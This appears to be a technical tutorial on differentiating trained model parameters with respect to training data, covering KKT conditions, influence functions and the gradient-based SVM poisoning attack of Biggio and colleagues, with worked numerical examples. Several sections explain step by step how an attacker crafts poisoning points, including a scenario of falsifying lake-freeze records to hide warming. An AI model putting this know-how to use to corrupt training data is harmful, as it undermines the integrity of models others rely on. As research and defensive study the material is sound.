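# How trained model parameters change with the training data: derivatives from KKT conditions and influence functions

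## What does it mean to differentiate a trained model with respect to its training data?

Training a machine learning model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the model fits a set of examples. How much the parameters would change with different examples matters to anyone who wants to explain a prediction by the examples behind it, or who worries that someone has tampered with the data. We can measure this by changing the data and retraining, but doing so for every change of interest soon takes too much computation. For models whose training ends at the minimum of a smooth function, the parameters at the minimum satisfy an equation that involves the training data. Differentiating this equation gives the rate at which the parameters change as an example changes, without retraining.

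Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out such a derivative in 2012 for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin. They wanted to study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derived one for smooth models in general to trace predictions back to training examples. Both results use the same calculus, which is easier to follow without the details of either.

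### The trained parameters as a function of the data

Take n training points z_1, …, z_n, where each z_i = (x_i, y_i) pairs an input with a label, and collect the model's p parameters in a vector θ. A loss function L(z_i, θ) measures how badly the model does on point z_i. The training loss is the average

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ).

Many learning algorithms add a penalty on large parameters, called regularisation. Here L includes that penalty, as in Koh and Liang's notation. The goal of training is to find θ̂, the value of θ that minimises R.

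The gradient ∇θR lists the slope of the training loss in each of the p parameters. The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives at θ̂, and it describes how quickly those slopes change as one moves away from the bottom: a narrow, steep-sided bowl has a large Hessian, a shallow one a small Hessian. At the bottom itself every slope is zero, so

(1/n) Σ ∇θL(z_i, θ̂) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition. Every minimum of a differentiable function satisfies it, but so do maxima and saddle points. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) includes this caution with its own derivation. If the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward along every line, it has at most one stationary point, which is the minimum.

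We can solve the condition for θ̂ explicitly in only a few models. Even logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a class probability, has no such formula, so software finds θ̂ by repeated small improvements. θ̂ is still a function of the data, because a strictly convex problem with a minimum has exactly one solution for each data set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelPred*, write this function as θ̂(D), where D is the whole data set flattened into one long vector, and train a neural network to imitate it. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, needed only the function's derivative, and identified the lack of an explicit expression for θ in terms of D as the main difficulty.

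We can find the slope of the circle x² + y² = 1 without solving for y. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives 2x + 2y(dy/dx) = 0, so dy/dx = −x/y. We can differentiate the stationarity condition in the same way, without an explicit formula for the trained parameters in terms of the data.

### Differentiating the stationarity condition

When one training input x_i varies and the other data stay fixed, the minimiser θ̂(x_i) is a function of x_i. Each minimiser satisfies the stationarity condition, so the gradient of the training loss at θ̂(x_i) is zero for every nearby value of x_i. The total derivative of this gradient with respect to x_i is therefore also zero.

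Now x_i enters this gradient in two ways: directly, through the loss of point i, and indirectly, because θ̂ moves with it. The chain rule adds up the two contributions:

(1/n) ∇x∇θL(z_i, θ̂) + H · dθ̂/dx_i = 0.

The term on the left is the slope that the shifted point creates at the old parameters. The term after it is the change of slope that comes from moving the parameters, and it has to cancel the other. Solving for the unknown gives the implicit derivative:

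dθ̂/dx_i = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(z_i, θ̂).

The cross derivative ∇x∇θL is a matrix with p rows and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of this point's loss in one parameter changes with one input coordinate. Shifting the point changes these slopes, and multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that change into a movement of the parameters. The parameters move less in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because a short move there is enough to offset the change in slope. Koh and Liang therefore read the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. The factor 1/n appears because point i contributes one n-th of the average loss, and the minus sign because the parameters move to cancel the change in slope.

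Zeng and colleagues prove a bound that contains the same factors. They assume that each point's loss has curvature at least α in every direction, that the learner adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², and that no column of the cross derivative is longer than B. The derivative of any single parameter with respect to the entire data set then has length at most B√(p(d+1)) / (√n(α+λ)), where d is the number of input coordinates. This bound shrinks as the curvature grows. It has √n rather than n in the denominator because the derivative has n blocks, each of size about 1/n, which gives it a length of about 1/√n.

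The argument above assumes that a minimiser θ̂(x_i) exists for nearby data and has a derivative. The implicit function theorem justifies this assumption. *On the Differentiability of the Solution to Convex Optimization Problems* (Barratt, 2018) states the theorem for a system with as many equations as unknowns. Suppose the equations are continuously differentiable near a solution, and the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible there. Then, close to that solution, the unknowns are a single-valued and continuously differentiable function of the other variables in the equations. The derivative of this function is minus the inverse of that matrix times the matrix of the equations' derivatives with respect to the other variables. Here the system is the stationarity condition and the unknowns are θ, so the matrix to invert is H.

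An appendix to *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) derives the same formula in two lines by letting both the solution and the data change slightly and requiring the first-order change in the equations to be zero. The resulting linear system has the same structure as the one Newton's method solves at each step toward the minimum. When the data shift slightly, the old parameters no longer quite satisfy the condition, and the derivative gives the single Newton-style correction that restores it to first order.

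### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the gradient at θ̂ is exactly zero, so θ̂ has to be an exact minimum, but numerical solvers only approximate one. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) warn in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that loose stopping thresholds can make the derivative too imprecise.

The loss also has to be smooth. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies the theorem to the minimum of a loss and requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable. The cross derivative must also exist and be continuous. A loss with a corner, such as the hinge loss of the support vector machine, does not meet these conditions as it stands.

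Finally, H must have an inverse. Suppose a data set contains the same input column twice, with a separate parameter for each copy. Only the sum of the two parameters affects the predictions, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is then flat in that direction, and H is singular. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² raises the curvature by λ in every direction, which makes H invertible if the loss is convex. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee an inverse. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at the minimum. Koh and Liang therefore assume that H is positive definite, which means that the curvature is positive in every direction.

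The loss does not strictly have to be convex over the whole parameter space. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that if the Hessian H is invertible at a minimum, the theorem gives exactly one minimiser in some neighbourhood of it for slightly altered data. This makes the minimiser a function of the data, and which function one obtains depends on the minimum one started from. A model with many minima therefore has a derivative at each minimum where H is invertible. These derivatives may differ, and none of them describes retraining that ends up near a different one of the original minima.

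The formula also does not depend on how training reached θ̂, including the learning rate, starting point and order of the examples. This is right if every run ends at the same minimum and questionable otherwise. The alternative is to differentiate the training run itself, update by update. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a method of this kind, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data so that the final model depends only on the data weights, and then works backward through the updates. The resulting derivative requires smooth updates but does not require training to reach a minimum, and it applies only to that particular run.

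### From parameters to a query

Few people care about the parameters for their own sake. The usual question concerns a query, a test example or some other behaviour of the model whose dependence on the training data is at issue. One more use of the chain rule answers it. For the loss on a test point z_test,

dL(z_test, θ̂)/dx_i = −(1/n) ∇θL(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(z_i, θ̂).

The result has one number for each coordinate of the training input, such as each pixel of an image. Koh and Liang use it to find the direction in which changing a training input raises the test loss fastest, and to identify the features of that input that matter most to the prediction.

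### An example with three points

Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) by minimizing the average loss, where each point has loss L = ½(y − θx)². The squared inputs sum to 14 and the products of input and label sum to 11, so the stationarity condition is (14θ − 11)/3 = 0, which gives θ̂ = 11/14 ≈ 0.786.

The Hessian is the average squared input, 14/3. The gradient of a single point's loss is θx² − xy, and differentiating that with respect to x gives the cross derivative 2θx − y, which for the third point equals 19/7 ≈ 2.71. Hence

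dθ̂/dx_3 = −(1/3) × (3/14) × (19/7) = −19/98 ≈ −0.194.

The derivative is negative, as a sketch would suggest. The line passes above the third point, at a height of about 2.36 against a label of 2. Moving the point to the right puts it further below the line and tilts the line down. The same calculation gives −0.041 for the first input and −0.082 for the second, so the fit is almost five times as sensitive to the third input as to the first.

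Least squares has an explicit solution, so we can easily check the derivative's prediction by refitting. Moving the third input from 3 to 3.1 gives θ̂ = 11.2/14.61 ≈ 0.7666, a change of −0.0191, where the derivative predicts −0.0194. Moving it to 4 gives 13/21 ≈ 0.619, a change of −0.167 against a predicted −0.194. The shift is ten times as large and the error about a hundred times as large, as expected when the term a linear approximation omits is quadratic. Deleting the third point is a larger change still, and the approximation is less accurate there.

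The query here is the loss on the test point (4, 2), where the fitted line predicts 3.14. The derivative of this loss with respect to θ is 32/7 ≈ 4.57. Multiplying it by −0.194, the derivative of θ with respect to the third training input, gives −0.886. Shifting that input by 0.1 should therefore lower the test loss by about 0.089, and refitting lowers it by 0.084. The relative error is slightly larger than before because the squared loss on the test point is also curved in θ.

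### What constraints add

Some learners minimise a loss subject to constraints on the parameters. The best permitted point may then lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the gradient is not zero because the loss would keep falling past the edge. In such cases, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the condition that the gradient is zero. They give each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution. The gradient of the loss and the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, must sum to zero. All constraints must hold, no inequality may have a negative multiplier, and any inequality that doesn't hold with equality must have multiplier zero. Barratt states that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a solution when the problem is convex and meets Slater's condition, which roughly requires that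 some point satisfy the inequalities strictly. Without constraints, only the zero-gradient condition remains, which is why Zeng and colleagues, like Muñoz-González and colleagues, call ∇θR = 0 a KKT condition.

Differentiation works much as before, with the multipliers as additional unknowns. Mei and Zhu stack the equalities among the conditions into one system. If the system's matrix of derivatives has full rank, the implicit function theorem gives the derivatives of the parameters and multipliers together. The technique is older than its use in machine learning. *Flexible Differentiable Optimization via Model Transformations* (2022), which describes software for this kind of differentiation, relates it to methods that Fiacco and McCormick published in 1968.

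If we require θ ≤ 0.7 in the three-point example, the unconstrained minimum of 0.786 is no longer allowed, so θ̂ is 0.7. The multiplier is 0.4, the rate at which the training loss is still falling as θ increases to the cap. A small shift in the third input no longer changes θ̂, so the derivative is zero. The multiplier changes instead, at a rate of −0.73 per unit of shift. With a cap of 0.9, the constraint is inactive, so its multiplier is zero and the derivative of θ̂ is −0.194, the same as without a cap.

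The derivative fails to exist only when the cap is exactly 11/14. In that case θ̂ equals the cap, but removing the cap would not change θ̂. Moving the third input to the right lowers θ̂ at a rate of 0.194, while moving it to the left leaves θ̂ at the cap, so the function has a kink. Barratt assumes that this case does not occur and considers the assumption normally satisfied in practical problems. In a support vector machine, every training point adds its own constraints, so such a kink can occur in many places.

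### Poisoning as a problem on two levels

An attacker who can alter training data does not set the parameters. The attacker chooses the data, the learner then minimises the training loss on them, and only the outcome decides whether the attack has worked. For a single poisoning point x_c with a fixed label, Muñoz-González and colleagues write the problem as

maximise over x_c the validation loss of θ̂, where θ̂ minimises the training loss on the data including x_c.

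One optimisation problem is nested inside another. Mei and Zhu point out that such two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Trial and error doesn't help either, because testing each candidate for x_c requires a training run and doesn't show which candidate to try next.

To get around this, the attacker replaces the inner minimisation with its KKT conditions. When the learner's problem is convex and regular, these conditions have the same solutions as the minimisation, and because they are equations, the attacker can differentiate them. The gradient of the attacker's objective is again the query formula, with the validation set as the query. The attacker trains the model, computes the gradient, moves x_c a short step uphill, returns it to the permitted range if necessary, and repeats until the validation loss stops rising. Each round still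 needs a new training run, but the attacker now knows which direction to move x_c. The method requires data that can vary continuously, such as pixel values or measurements, and Mei and Zhu leave attacks that switch labels to later work.

Their version of the outer problem also penalizes the attacker's effort, and the choice of penalty can change the form of the attack. Their example uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through these 101 counts falls by 0.1 days a year, and the imagined attacker wants to hide the warming by altering counts until the slope is no longer negative. If the penalty is the sum of squared changes, the optimal attack makes small changes across the record, in proportion to each year's effect on the slope. If the penalty is the sum of absolute changes, the optimal attack changes only one year's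 count.

### Statistical ancestry

Statisticians differentiated estimates with respect to data long before this, though they more often varied an observation's weight than its value. The jackknife, a standard method for estimating the variance and bias of an estimate, recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, noted that leaving out an observation amounts to giving it zero weight. He proposed giving it slightly less weight than the others instead, and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero.

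One of Jaeckel's examples is an estimate T defined as the root of Σ w_i h(X_i, T) = 0, where w_i is the weight on observation X_i. Differentiating this equation with respect to w_k gives −h(X_k, T) divided by Σ w_i h₂(X_i, T), where h₂ is the derivative of h with respect to the parameter. If h is the gradient of a loss, the denominator is the Hessian of a model with one parameter. Jaeckel notes that he is differentiating with respect to the weight "rather than the value", so his derivative has the point's gradient where the one above has the cross derivative. Koh and Liang also start from the derivative with respect to the weight.

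Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the distribution of the data. He used what he called "essentially the first derivative" of that function to study how robust the estimate is to small departures from the assumed model. Between 1977 and 1982, Cook, and Cook and Weisberg, turned related ideas into regression diagnostics for finding the observations that most affect a fitted model. The problems were small. Koh and Liang cite one with 24 observations and 10 parameters, which could be solved exactly without shortcuts for the Hessian.

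The approximation is old, but its accuracy is still not settled. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the idea to an expansion that von Mises published in the 1940s. They also report that, before their paper, every finite-sample analysis of how accurately the approximation predicts the effect of removing training data relied on unrealistic assumptions of strong convexity.

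## How do Biggio and colleagues obtain the derivative for a support vector machine?

The support vector machine's loss has a corner, so the derivation for smooth losses does not apply directly. But we can write the same learner as a smooth problem with constraints, whose KKT conditions replace the stationarity condition. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) differentiate these conditions with respect to the position of one training point, which they assume an attacker has added.

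### The soft-margin support vector machine

In its simplest form, a support vector machine assigns an input x to one of two classes, labelled −1 and +1, by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The weight vector w sets the direction of the boundary f(x) = 0, and the bias b shifts it. A point with label y is on the correct side if y f(x) is positive. The machine is trained to make y f(x) ≥ 1, which also keeps the point out of a strip around the boundary, called the margin. The margin extends 1/‖w‖ to either side of the boundary, so a shorter w makes it wider.

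Few real data sets leave such a strip empty. The soft-margin version therefore allows each point a violation ξ_i, called its slack, and solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

The smallest slack that satisfies both constraints is max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), which is the hinge loss. The constant C is the weight on each unit of slack in the objective. A large C favours reducing violations over widening the margin, so it corresponds to weak regularisation.

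Let α_i be the multiplier of point i's first constraint. The KKT condition on the gradient with respect to w gives w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, so the weight vector is a combination of training inputs. The same condition for b gives the balance condition Σ α_i y_i = 0, and for each slack ξ_i it makes the multiplier of ξ_i ≥ 0 equal to C − α_i. Since no multiplier may be negative, α_i lies between 0 and C.

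With w written this way, f(x) = Σ α_j y_j (x_j·x) + b, and the training inputs appear only in inner products. A kernel K(x_j, x) replaces each inner product with that of the transformed inputs in a feature space, which may have far more dimensions. The kernel can be evaluated without computing the transformation, and a flat boundary in the feature space can be curved in the input space. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain this background at more length in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* and extend the earlier work on poisoning. Both texts define a matrix Q with entries Q_ij = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j).

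### Three groups of training points

Define g_i = y_i f(x_i) − 1, or in terms of the multipliers

g_i = Σ_j Q_ij α_j + y_i b − 1.

The quantity g_i is positive for a point outside the strip on its own side, zero for a point on the edge, and negative for a point inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. The KKT rule that an inactive constraint has a zero multiplier links g_i to α_i.

A reserve point has α_i = 0. The multiplier of its slack constraint is then C, so its slack is zero and g_i ≥ 0. It contributes nothing to w, and deleting it would leave the classifier unchanged. A margin support vector has α_i strictly between 0 and C. Both of its constraints hold with equality, so it lies on the edge of the strip and g_i = 0. An error support vector has α_i = C. Its slack may be positive, so g_i ≤ 0. Despite the name, the classifier may still classify it correctly, because a point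 inside the strip can be on the correct side of the boundary.

Suppose a training point moves slightly and no point changes group. The reserve points keep α_i = 0 and the error support vectors keep α_i = C. Only the bias and the multipliers of the margin support vectors can change, and they must change so that every margin support vector stays on the edge and the two classes stay in balance. With s margin support vectors, this gives s + 1 equations in s + 1 unknowns.

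### The idea from incremental training

This way of following a solution comes from an algorithm for training on one point at a time. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2001), Cauwenberghs and Poggio start a new point at α_c = 0 and, if that violates the KKT conditions, gradually raise α_c. As α_c rises, the margin multipliers and the bias change so that the conditions continue to hold for all earlier points. Cauwenberghs and Poggio call these changes "adiabatic", a term from physics for a change during which a system stays in equilibrium.

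As long as the groups stay the same, all the other quantities change in proportion to α_c, so the algorithm can find by division how far α_c can rise before the first point reaches the limit of its group. It raises α_c by that amount, reassigns the point, recomputes the rates and repeats until the new point reaches the edge of the strip or α_c reaches C. The result is the same as training on all the data at once.

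Running the procedure backwards removes a point and gives an exact leave-one-out result. Cauwenberghs and Poggio compare this with an older approximation by Opper and Winther, which amounts to extrapolating the first straight segment of the path. They find the approximation satisfactory in most cases but not all. The poisoning derivative is also the slope of a first segment, but on a path where the point's position changes instead of its multiplier.

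Laskov knew the algorithm well because he and his co-authors had analysed its convergence and developed a faster implementation in *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (Laskov, Gehl and colleagues, 2006).

### Differentiating with the groups held fixed

Let (x_c, y_c) be the attack point, with its label fixed, and let u be one coordinate of x_c. Assume for now that the attack point is an error support vector, so α_c stays at C. The subscript s marks the margin support vectors. Their multipliers form the vector α_s, and their labels form the vector y_s. Q_ss is the block of Q whose rows and columns both correspond to these vectors, and Q_sc is the column that pairs them with the attack point.

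Moving x_c changes g for the margin support vectors directly, through Q_sc, and indirectly, through α_s and b. Biggio and colleagues set the total change to zero and do the same for the balance condition:

Q_ss ∂α_s/∂u + y_s ∂b/∂u + α_c ∂Q_sc/∂u = 0

y_sᵀ ∂α_s/∂u = 0.

This is a linear system whose matrix is Q_ss bordered by y_s, with a zero in the corner. Cauwenberghs and Poggio use the same matrix and point out that it is symmetric but not positive definite. Only the right-hand side differs. Theirs contains Q_sc because they change the attack point's multiplier, while this one contains the derivative of Q_sc because the point moves.

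The attacker wants to raise the hinge loss on a validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For a validation point k, the product rule gives

∂g_k/∂u = Q_ks ∂α_s/∂u + α_c ∂Q_kc/∂u + y_k ∂b/∂u.

The hinge loss on this point is −g_k if g_k is negative and zero otherwise. The gradient of the total loss is therefore minus the sum of the derivatives of g_k over the validation points with positive loss. Leaving out the other points also avoids most of the difficulty with the corner in the hinge loss, since the loss has no derivative only at a validation point where g_k = 0.

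The final formula in the 2012 paper omits the minus sign. It sums the derivatives of g_k, so a programmer who copied it literally would move the attack point in the direction that lowers the loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which Biggio co-wrote, restates the gradient with the minus sign, if we read its α_c as including the label y_c.

Every term in the gradient contains α_c as a factor, because ∂α_s/∂u and ∂b/∂u are proportional to it. This factor is largest for an error support vector, where α_c = C. For a reserve point, α_c = 0, so the gradient is zero. Biggio and colleagues start by copying a point from the class under attack and flipping its label, which usually puts the copy well inside the strip or on the wrong side. They warn that a point that starts too close to the edge may become a reserve point as it moves, and the attack then makes no progress.

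### Why kernel derivatives are enough

The attack point's coordinates enter the equations only through kernel values, so once the learner has found α and b, the attacker needs only the derivative of K(x_i, x_c) with respect to x_c, where x_i is a margin support vector or a validation point. For the linear kernel x_i·x_c, the derivative is x_i. For the polynomial kernel (x_i·x_c + R)^d, it is d(x_i·x_c + R)^(d−1) x_i. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−γ‖x_i − x_c‖²), it is 2γK(x_i, x_c)(x_i − x_c).

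In the 2012 paper, these expressions have an extra factor t, the step size, because Biggio and colleagues differentiate with respect to the direction in which the point moves a distance t. In the 2014 chapter, they differentiate with respect to the point's position, so the factor does not appear. The factor does not affect the attack, which rescales the gradient to length one.

The gradient that Biggio and colleagues derive is a vector in the input space, so each step yields an input that the attacker can submit, at least where the attacker can set the features directly, as with the pixels of an image. If the attacker instead worked out the best point in feature space, then with a nonlinear kernel they would still have to find an input that maps to it, and such an input may not exist. Biggio and colleagues name two earlier attacks with this limitation.

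### Four points in the plane

Take a linear kernel and C = 0.5. The solution for the four points below is w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0.

| Point | Label | α | y f(x) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.375 | 1 | margin |
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0.375 | 1 | margin |
| (0.5, 0) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | error |
| (0, 1), the attack point | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | error |

Adding up α_i y_i x_i reproduces w, and the multipliers of the two classes both sum to 0.875, so the balance condition holds.

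When the attack point moves upward, its inner products with the margin support vectors do not change, because those vectors have no vertical coordinate. The multipliers and the bias therefore do not change either. But the attack point contributes α_c y_c x_c = −0.5 x_c to w, so w₂ falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit the point moves, and the boundary tilts.

If it moves to the right instead, its contribution lowers w₁ at the same rate of 0.5, which would take both margin support vectors off the edge. Their multipliers have to make up for this. Write dα₁ and dα₂ for the rates of change of the two multipliers and db for that of the bias. The linear system is

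−dα₁ + dα₂ = 0, −db + dα₁ + dα₂ = 0.5, db + dα₁ + dα₂ = 0.5,

with the solution db = 0 and dα₁ = dα₂ = 0.25. The two multipliers together raise w₁ by 0.5, exactly what the attack point takes away, so the classifier stays the same while the numbers behind it change.

For a validation point at (1, 1) with label +1, f and the hinge loss are both 0.5. The gradient of this loss with respect to the attack point has a horizontal component of 0 and a vertical component of 0.5, so the attacker should move the point up. Retraining with the attack point at (0, 1.1) gives w₂ = −0.55 and a loss of 0.55, as the derivative predicts.

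### When a point changes group

The prediction fails once the attack point rises far enough to reach the edge of the strip. At height h, w₂ = −0.5h and the attack point's own value of y f(x) is 0.5h², which reaches 1 at h = √2 ≈ 1.414. The point then becomes a margin support vector, and its multiplier, which had stayed at 0.5, starts to fall as 1/h². Beyond this height w₂ is −1/h, so raising the point further tilts the boundary back. The derivative of w₂ jumps from −0.5 to +0.5, and the loss on the validation point falls after peaking at 0.707. With the attack point at (0, 2), the original derivative predicts w₂ = −1, but retraining gives −0.5, the same value as at the start of the attack.

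The derivative also holds only over a limited distance when the attack point moves right. After a shift of 0.5, the two margin multipliers reach their upper bound, C = 0.5. They can't rise further to offset the attack point's movement, so w₁, which had been constant, starts to fall at a rate of 0.5. After a shift of 1, w₁ is 0.75, whereas the derivative at the start predicts no change.

In both cases the solution is continuous in w, but its slope jumps, as it does when a minimiser reaches a cap on its value. Where the slope jumps, a point has α_i equal to 0 or C and also lies exactly on the edge. Cauwenberghs and Poggio allow for this by writing the condition for reserve points as g_i ≥ 0 and the condition for error support vectors as g_i ≤ 0. Biggio and colleagues use strict inequalities, which exclude this case, and state that the solution changes smoothly only while no point moves between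 the three groups.

After a rightward shift of more than 0.5, no margin support vector is left and the bias b is no longer unique. With a shift of 1, any b between −0.25 and 0.25 gives the same minimum. Burges and Crisp (1999) had shown in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that a solution can fail to be unique only if all support vectors have their multipliers at C. The usual way of finding b, from the points on the edge, then does not work. Laskov and colleagues treat this as a special case in incremental training and let b move freely until some point reaches the edge and can join the margin group. This remedy is not available for the derivative, because without margin support vectors the bordered matrix shrinks to a single zero. Biggio and Demontis's attack module *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, in the Python library secml, then keeps only the direct term, α_c ∂Q_kc/∂u. In the example this gives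 the correct change in w and treats b as fixed, although the training problem does not determine b.

Ideally, an attacker would move the attack point just far enough for some point to change group. In incremental training, a single division gives the corresponding distance, because everything changes in proportion to α_c. When the attack point moves, most kernels make the changes nonlinear, and even in the four-point example the attack point's own y f(x) is quadratic in its height. Biggio and colleagues consider the largest safe step difficult to determine in general. They also reject a line search, the usual method of trying several step lengths, because updating the solution after a large step could require too much computation.

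They instead fix a small step length t and solve again after every step. They find each solution by incremental training, starting from the solution without the attack point. Each new solution has the correct groups, so a wrong prediction affects only one short step. In the four-point example with t = 0.1, the attacker reaches a height of 1.4 and a loss of 0.70, close to the peak. The next step crosses the kink and lowers the loss to 0.67, so the attack stops.

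Biggio and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial two-dimensional data, with two Gaussian classes of 25 training points each. They mapped the actual validation loss by retraining the classifier with the attack point at positions throughout a square, then drew the path of the attack on this map. With both a linear and an RBF kernel, the path led to what they describe as a reasonably good local maximum. For the linear kernel, this was a corner of the box in which they had confined the attack point. The loss surface is not convex, so a different starting point may lead to a different maximum.

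*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a later paper on the same attack, uses a line search. The search halves an interval of step lengths up to 20 times, and poisoning requires retraining the classifier for each length tried. The attack usually converged after about a hundred steps.

### Solving the linear system

Biggio and colleagues also solve the system in closed form. With v = Q_ss⁻¹y_s and ζ = y_sᵀv, they obtain

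∂α_s/∂u = −α_c (Q_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) ∂Q_sc/∂u

∂b/∂u = −α_c (vᵀ/ζ) ∂Q_sc/∂u.

Both lines require Q_ss to be invertible. In the four-point example it is not, because all four of its entries are 1. The bordered system still had a unique solution, so a unique solution does not require Q_ss to be invertible.

The bordered matrix is singular only if some nonzero vector a satisfies both Q_ss a = 0 and y_sᵀa = 0. With a linear kernel, this happens when the margin support vectors are affinely dependent, for example when three of them lie on one line. Q_ss itself is singular whenever they are linearly dependent, as (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are, because the line through them passes through the origin. Moving the origin should not affect a classifier with a bias. If we shift all four points up by one, Q_ss becomes twice the identity matrix, and the closed form gives 0.25 for both multipliers, as before. With an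 RBF kernel, neither matrix is singular as long as the points are distinct.

Solving the bordered system directly is therefore safer, but its matrix can still be singular or nearly singular. Laskov and colleagues keep points out of the margin group if adding them would make the matrix singular, and Biggio and Demontis add 10⁻⁹ to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it.

### An attack point on the margin

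The derivation above took the attack point to be an error support vector. Biggio and colleagues do not make this restriction, and state their differentiated equation for every margin support vector. If the attack point is one of them, the equation is incomplete. For any other margin point i, moving x_c changes only one entry in the sum Σ_j Q_ij α_j, the one with j = c. For the attack point itself, all entries Q_cj change, because every one of them contains x_c. The printed equation includes the change in Q_cc and omits

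Σ_{j≠c} α_j ∂Q_cj/∂u,

where the sum runs over all the other support vectors. The paper does not discuss this case, but a calculation with two points, independent of the paper, is enough to show the effect.

A linear SVM with C = 1, trained on a point at −1 with label −1 and a point at +1 with label +1, has the solution w = 1, b = 0 and α = 0.5 for both points, so both are margin support vectors. If the positive point moves to 1 + t, both points have to stay on the margin, which gives w = 2/(2 + t), b = −t/(2 + t) and α = 2/(2 + t)². At t = 0, the bias and both multipliers change at a rate of −0.5.

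With 2x_c as the derivative of K(x_c, x_c) = x_c², the printed equation gives −0.25 for the bias and −0.375 for the multipliers. (The paper's formula for the linear kernel, read literally, gives x_c instead, and the results become 0 and −0.25.) The omitted term equals 0.5 in this example, and adding it to the attack point's equation restores the correct rates. The printed equation also gives the wrong speed for the boundary. The boundary lies midway between the two points, so it must move half as fast as the positive point, but the equation gives a quarter as fast.

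Biggio and colleagues do not correct this in their 2014 chapter, where they repeat the differentiated equations, again for all margin support vectors. The version in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* has no additional term either. The code by Biggio and Demontis contains a disabled test that would return a zero gradient for any attack point with α_c below C, next to a disabled warning that the point is not an error vector. The active test excludes only reserve points, so the code applies the incomplete formula to attack points on the margin.

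An attack that starts from a flipped label normally has α_c = C at first, and the formula is correct there. The omission matters once the point has moved to the edge of the strip, as it did at a height of 1.414 in the four-point example. For the upward direction in that example, the omitted terms are zero because the other support vectors all have a vertical coordinate of zero. In general the terms are nonzero, so the attacker follows a wrong gradient even if the step is small and the groups stay the same.

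## How do Koh and Liang obtain it for a general smooth model?

Biggio and colleagues' equations hold only for support vector machines, because they depend on the three groups of training points. Koh and Liang assume a training loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with a positive definite Hessian, and place no other restrictions on the model. Like Jaeckel, they start from the weight of a training point. They treat an edit to a point as a transfer of weight from its old version to its new one, so the same calculation covers removals, small shifts and changes with no intermediate steps, such as replacing a word.

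### Upweighting a training point

Each training point has weight 1/n in the training loss R. Suppose one point z gets a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and its minimiser θ̂_ε satisfies

∇θR(θ̂_ε) + ε∇θL(z, θ̂_ε) = 0.

We differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The gradient of R changes only because the parameters move, at a rate of ∇²R times dθ̂_ε/dε. The product rule splits the derivative of the other term into ∇θL(z, θ̂_ε) and a part that still contains the factor ε. At ε = 0 that part vanishes and ∇²R is the Hessian H, which leaves

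H · dθ̂_ε/dε + ∇θL(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂_ε/dε = −H⁻¹∇θL(z, θ̂).

This is the influence function for the parameters. The loss on z falls fastest in the direction −∇θL(z, θ̂). At θ̂ these vectors sum to zero over the training set, and extra weight on z makes the sum nonzero. As with a shifted input, multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the parameter change that brings the sum back to zero.

Koh and Liang derive the result with a Taylor expansion, which they describe as "not fully rigorous". *RelatIF* (2020) derives it from the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a path of stationary points, but these might not all be minima. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) uses continuity to show that a Hessian that is positive definite at ε = 0 stays positive definite for small enough ε, so the stationary points near θ̂ are still strict local minima.

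### Removing a point

Setting ε = −1/n cancels the point's weight. What remains is the sum of the other losses divided by n, and dividing by n − 1 instead would not change where the minimum lies. The step from removal to ε = −1/n is therefore exact. The approximation comes from using the derivative at ε = 0 for the whole distance:

θ̂_{−z} − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇θL(z, θ̂).

The minus sign has disappeared because ε is negative. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) instead defines ε as the weight removed, so removing the point corresponds to ε = +1/n. It also notes that, for strongly convex losses, the objective is guaranteed to stay strongly convex only up to that value. Beyond it, the point's loss would have a negative weight.

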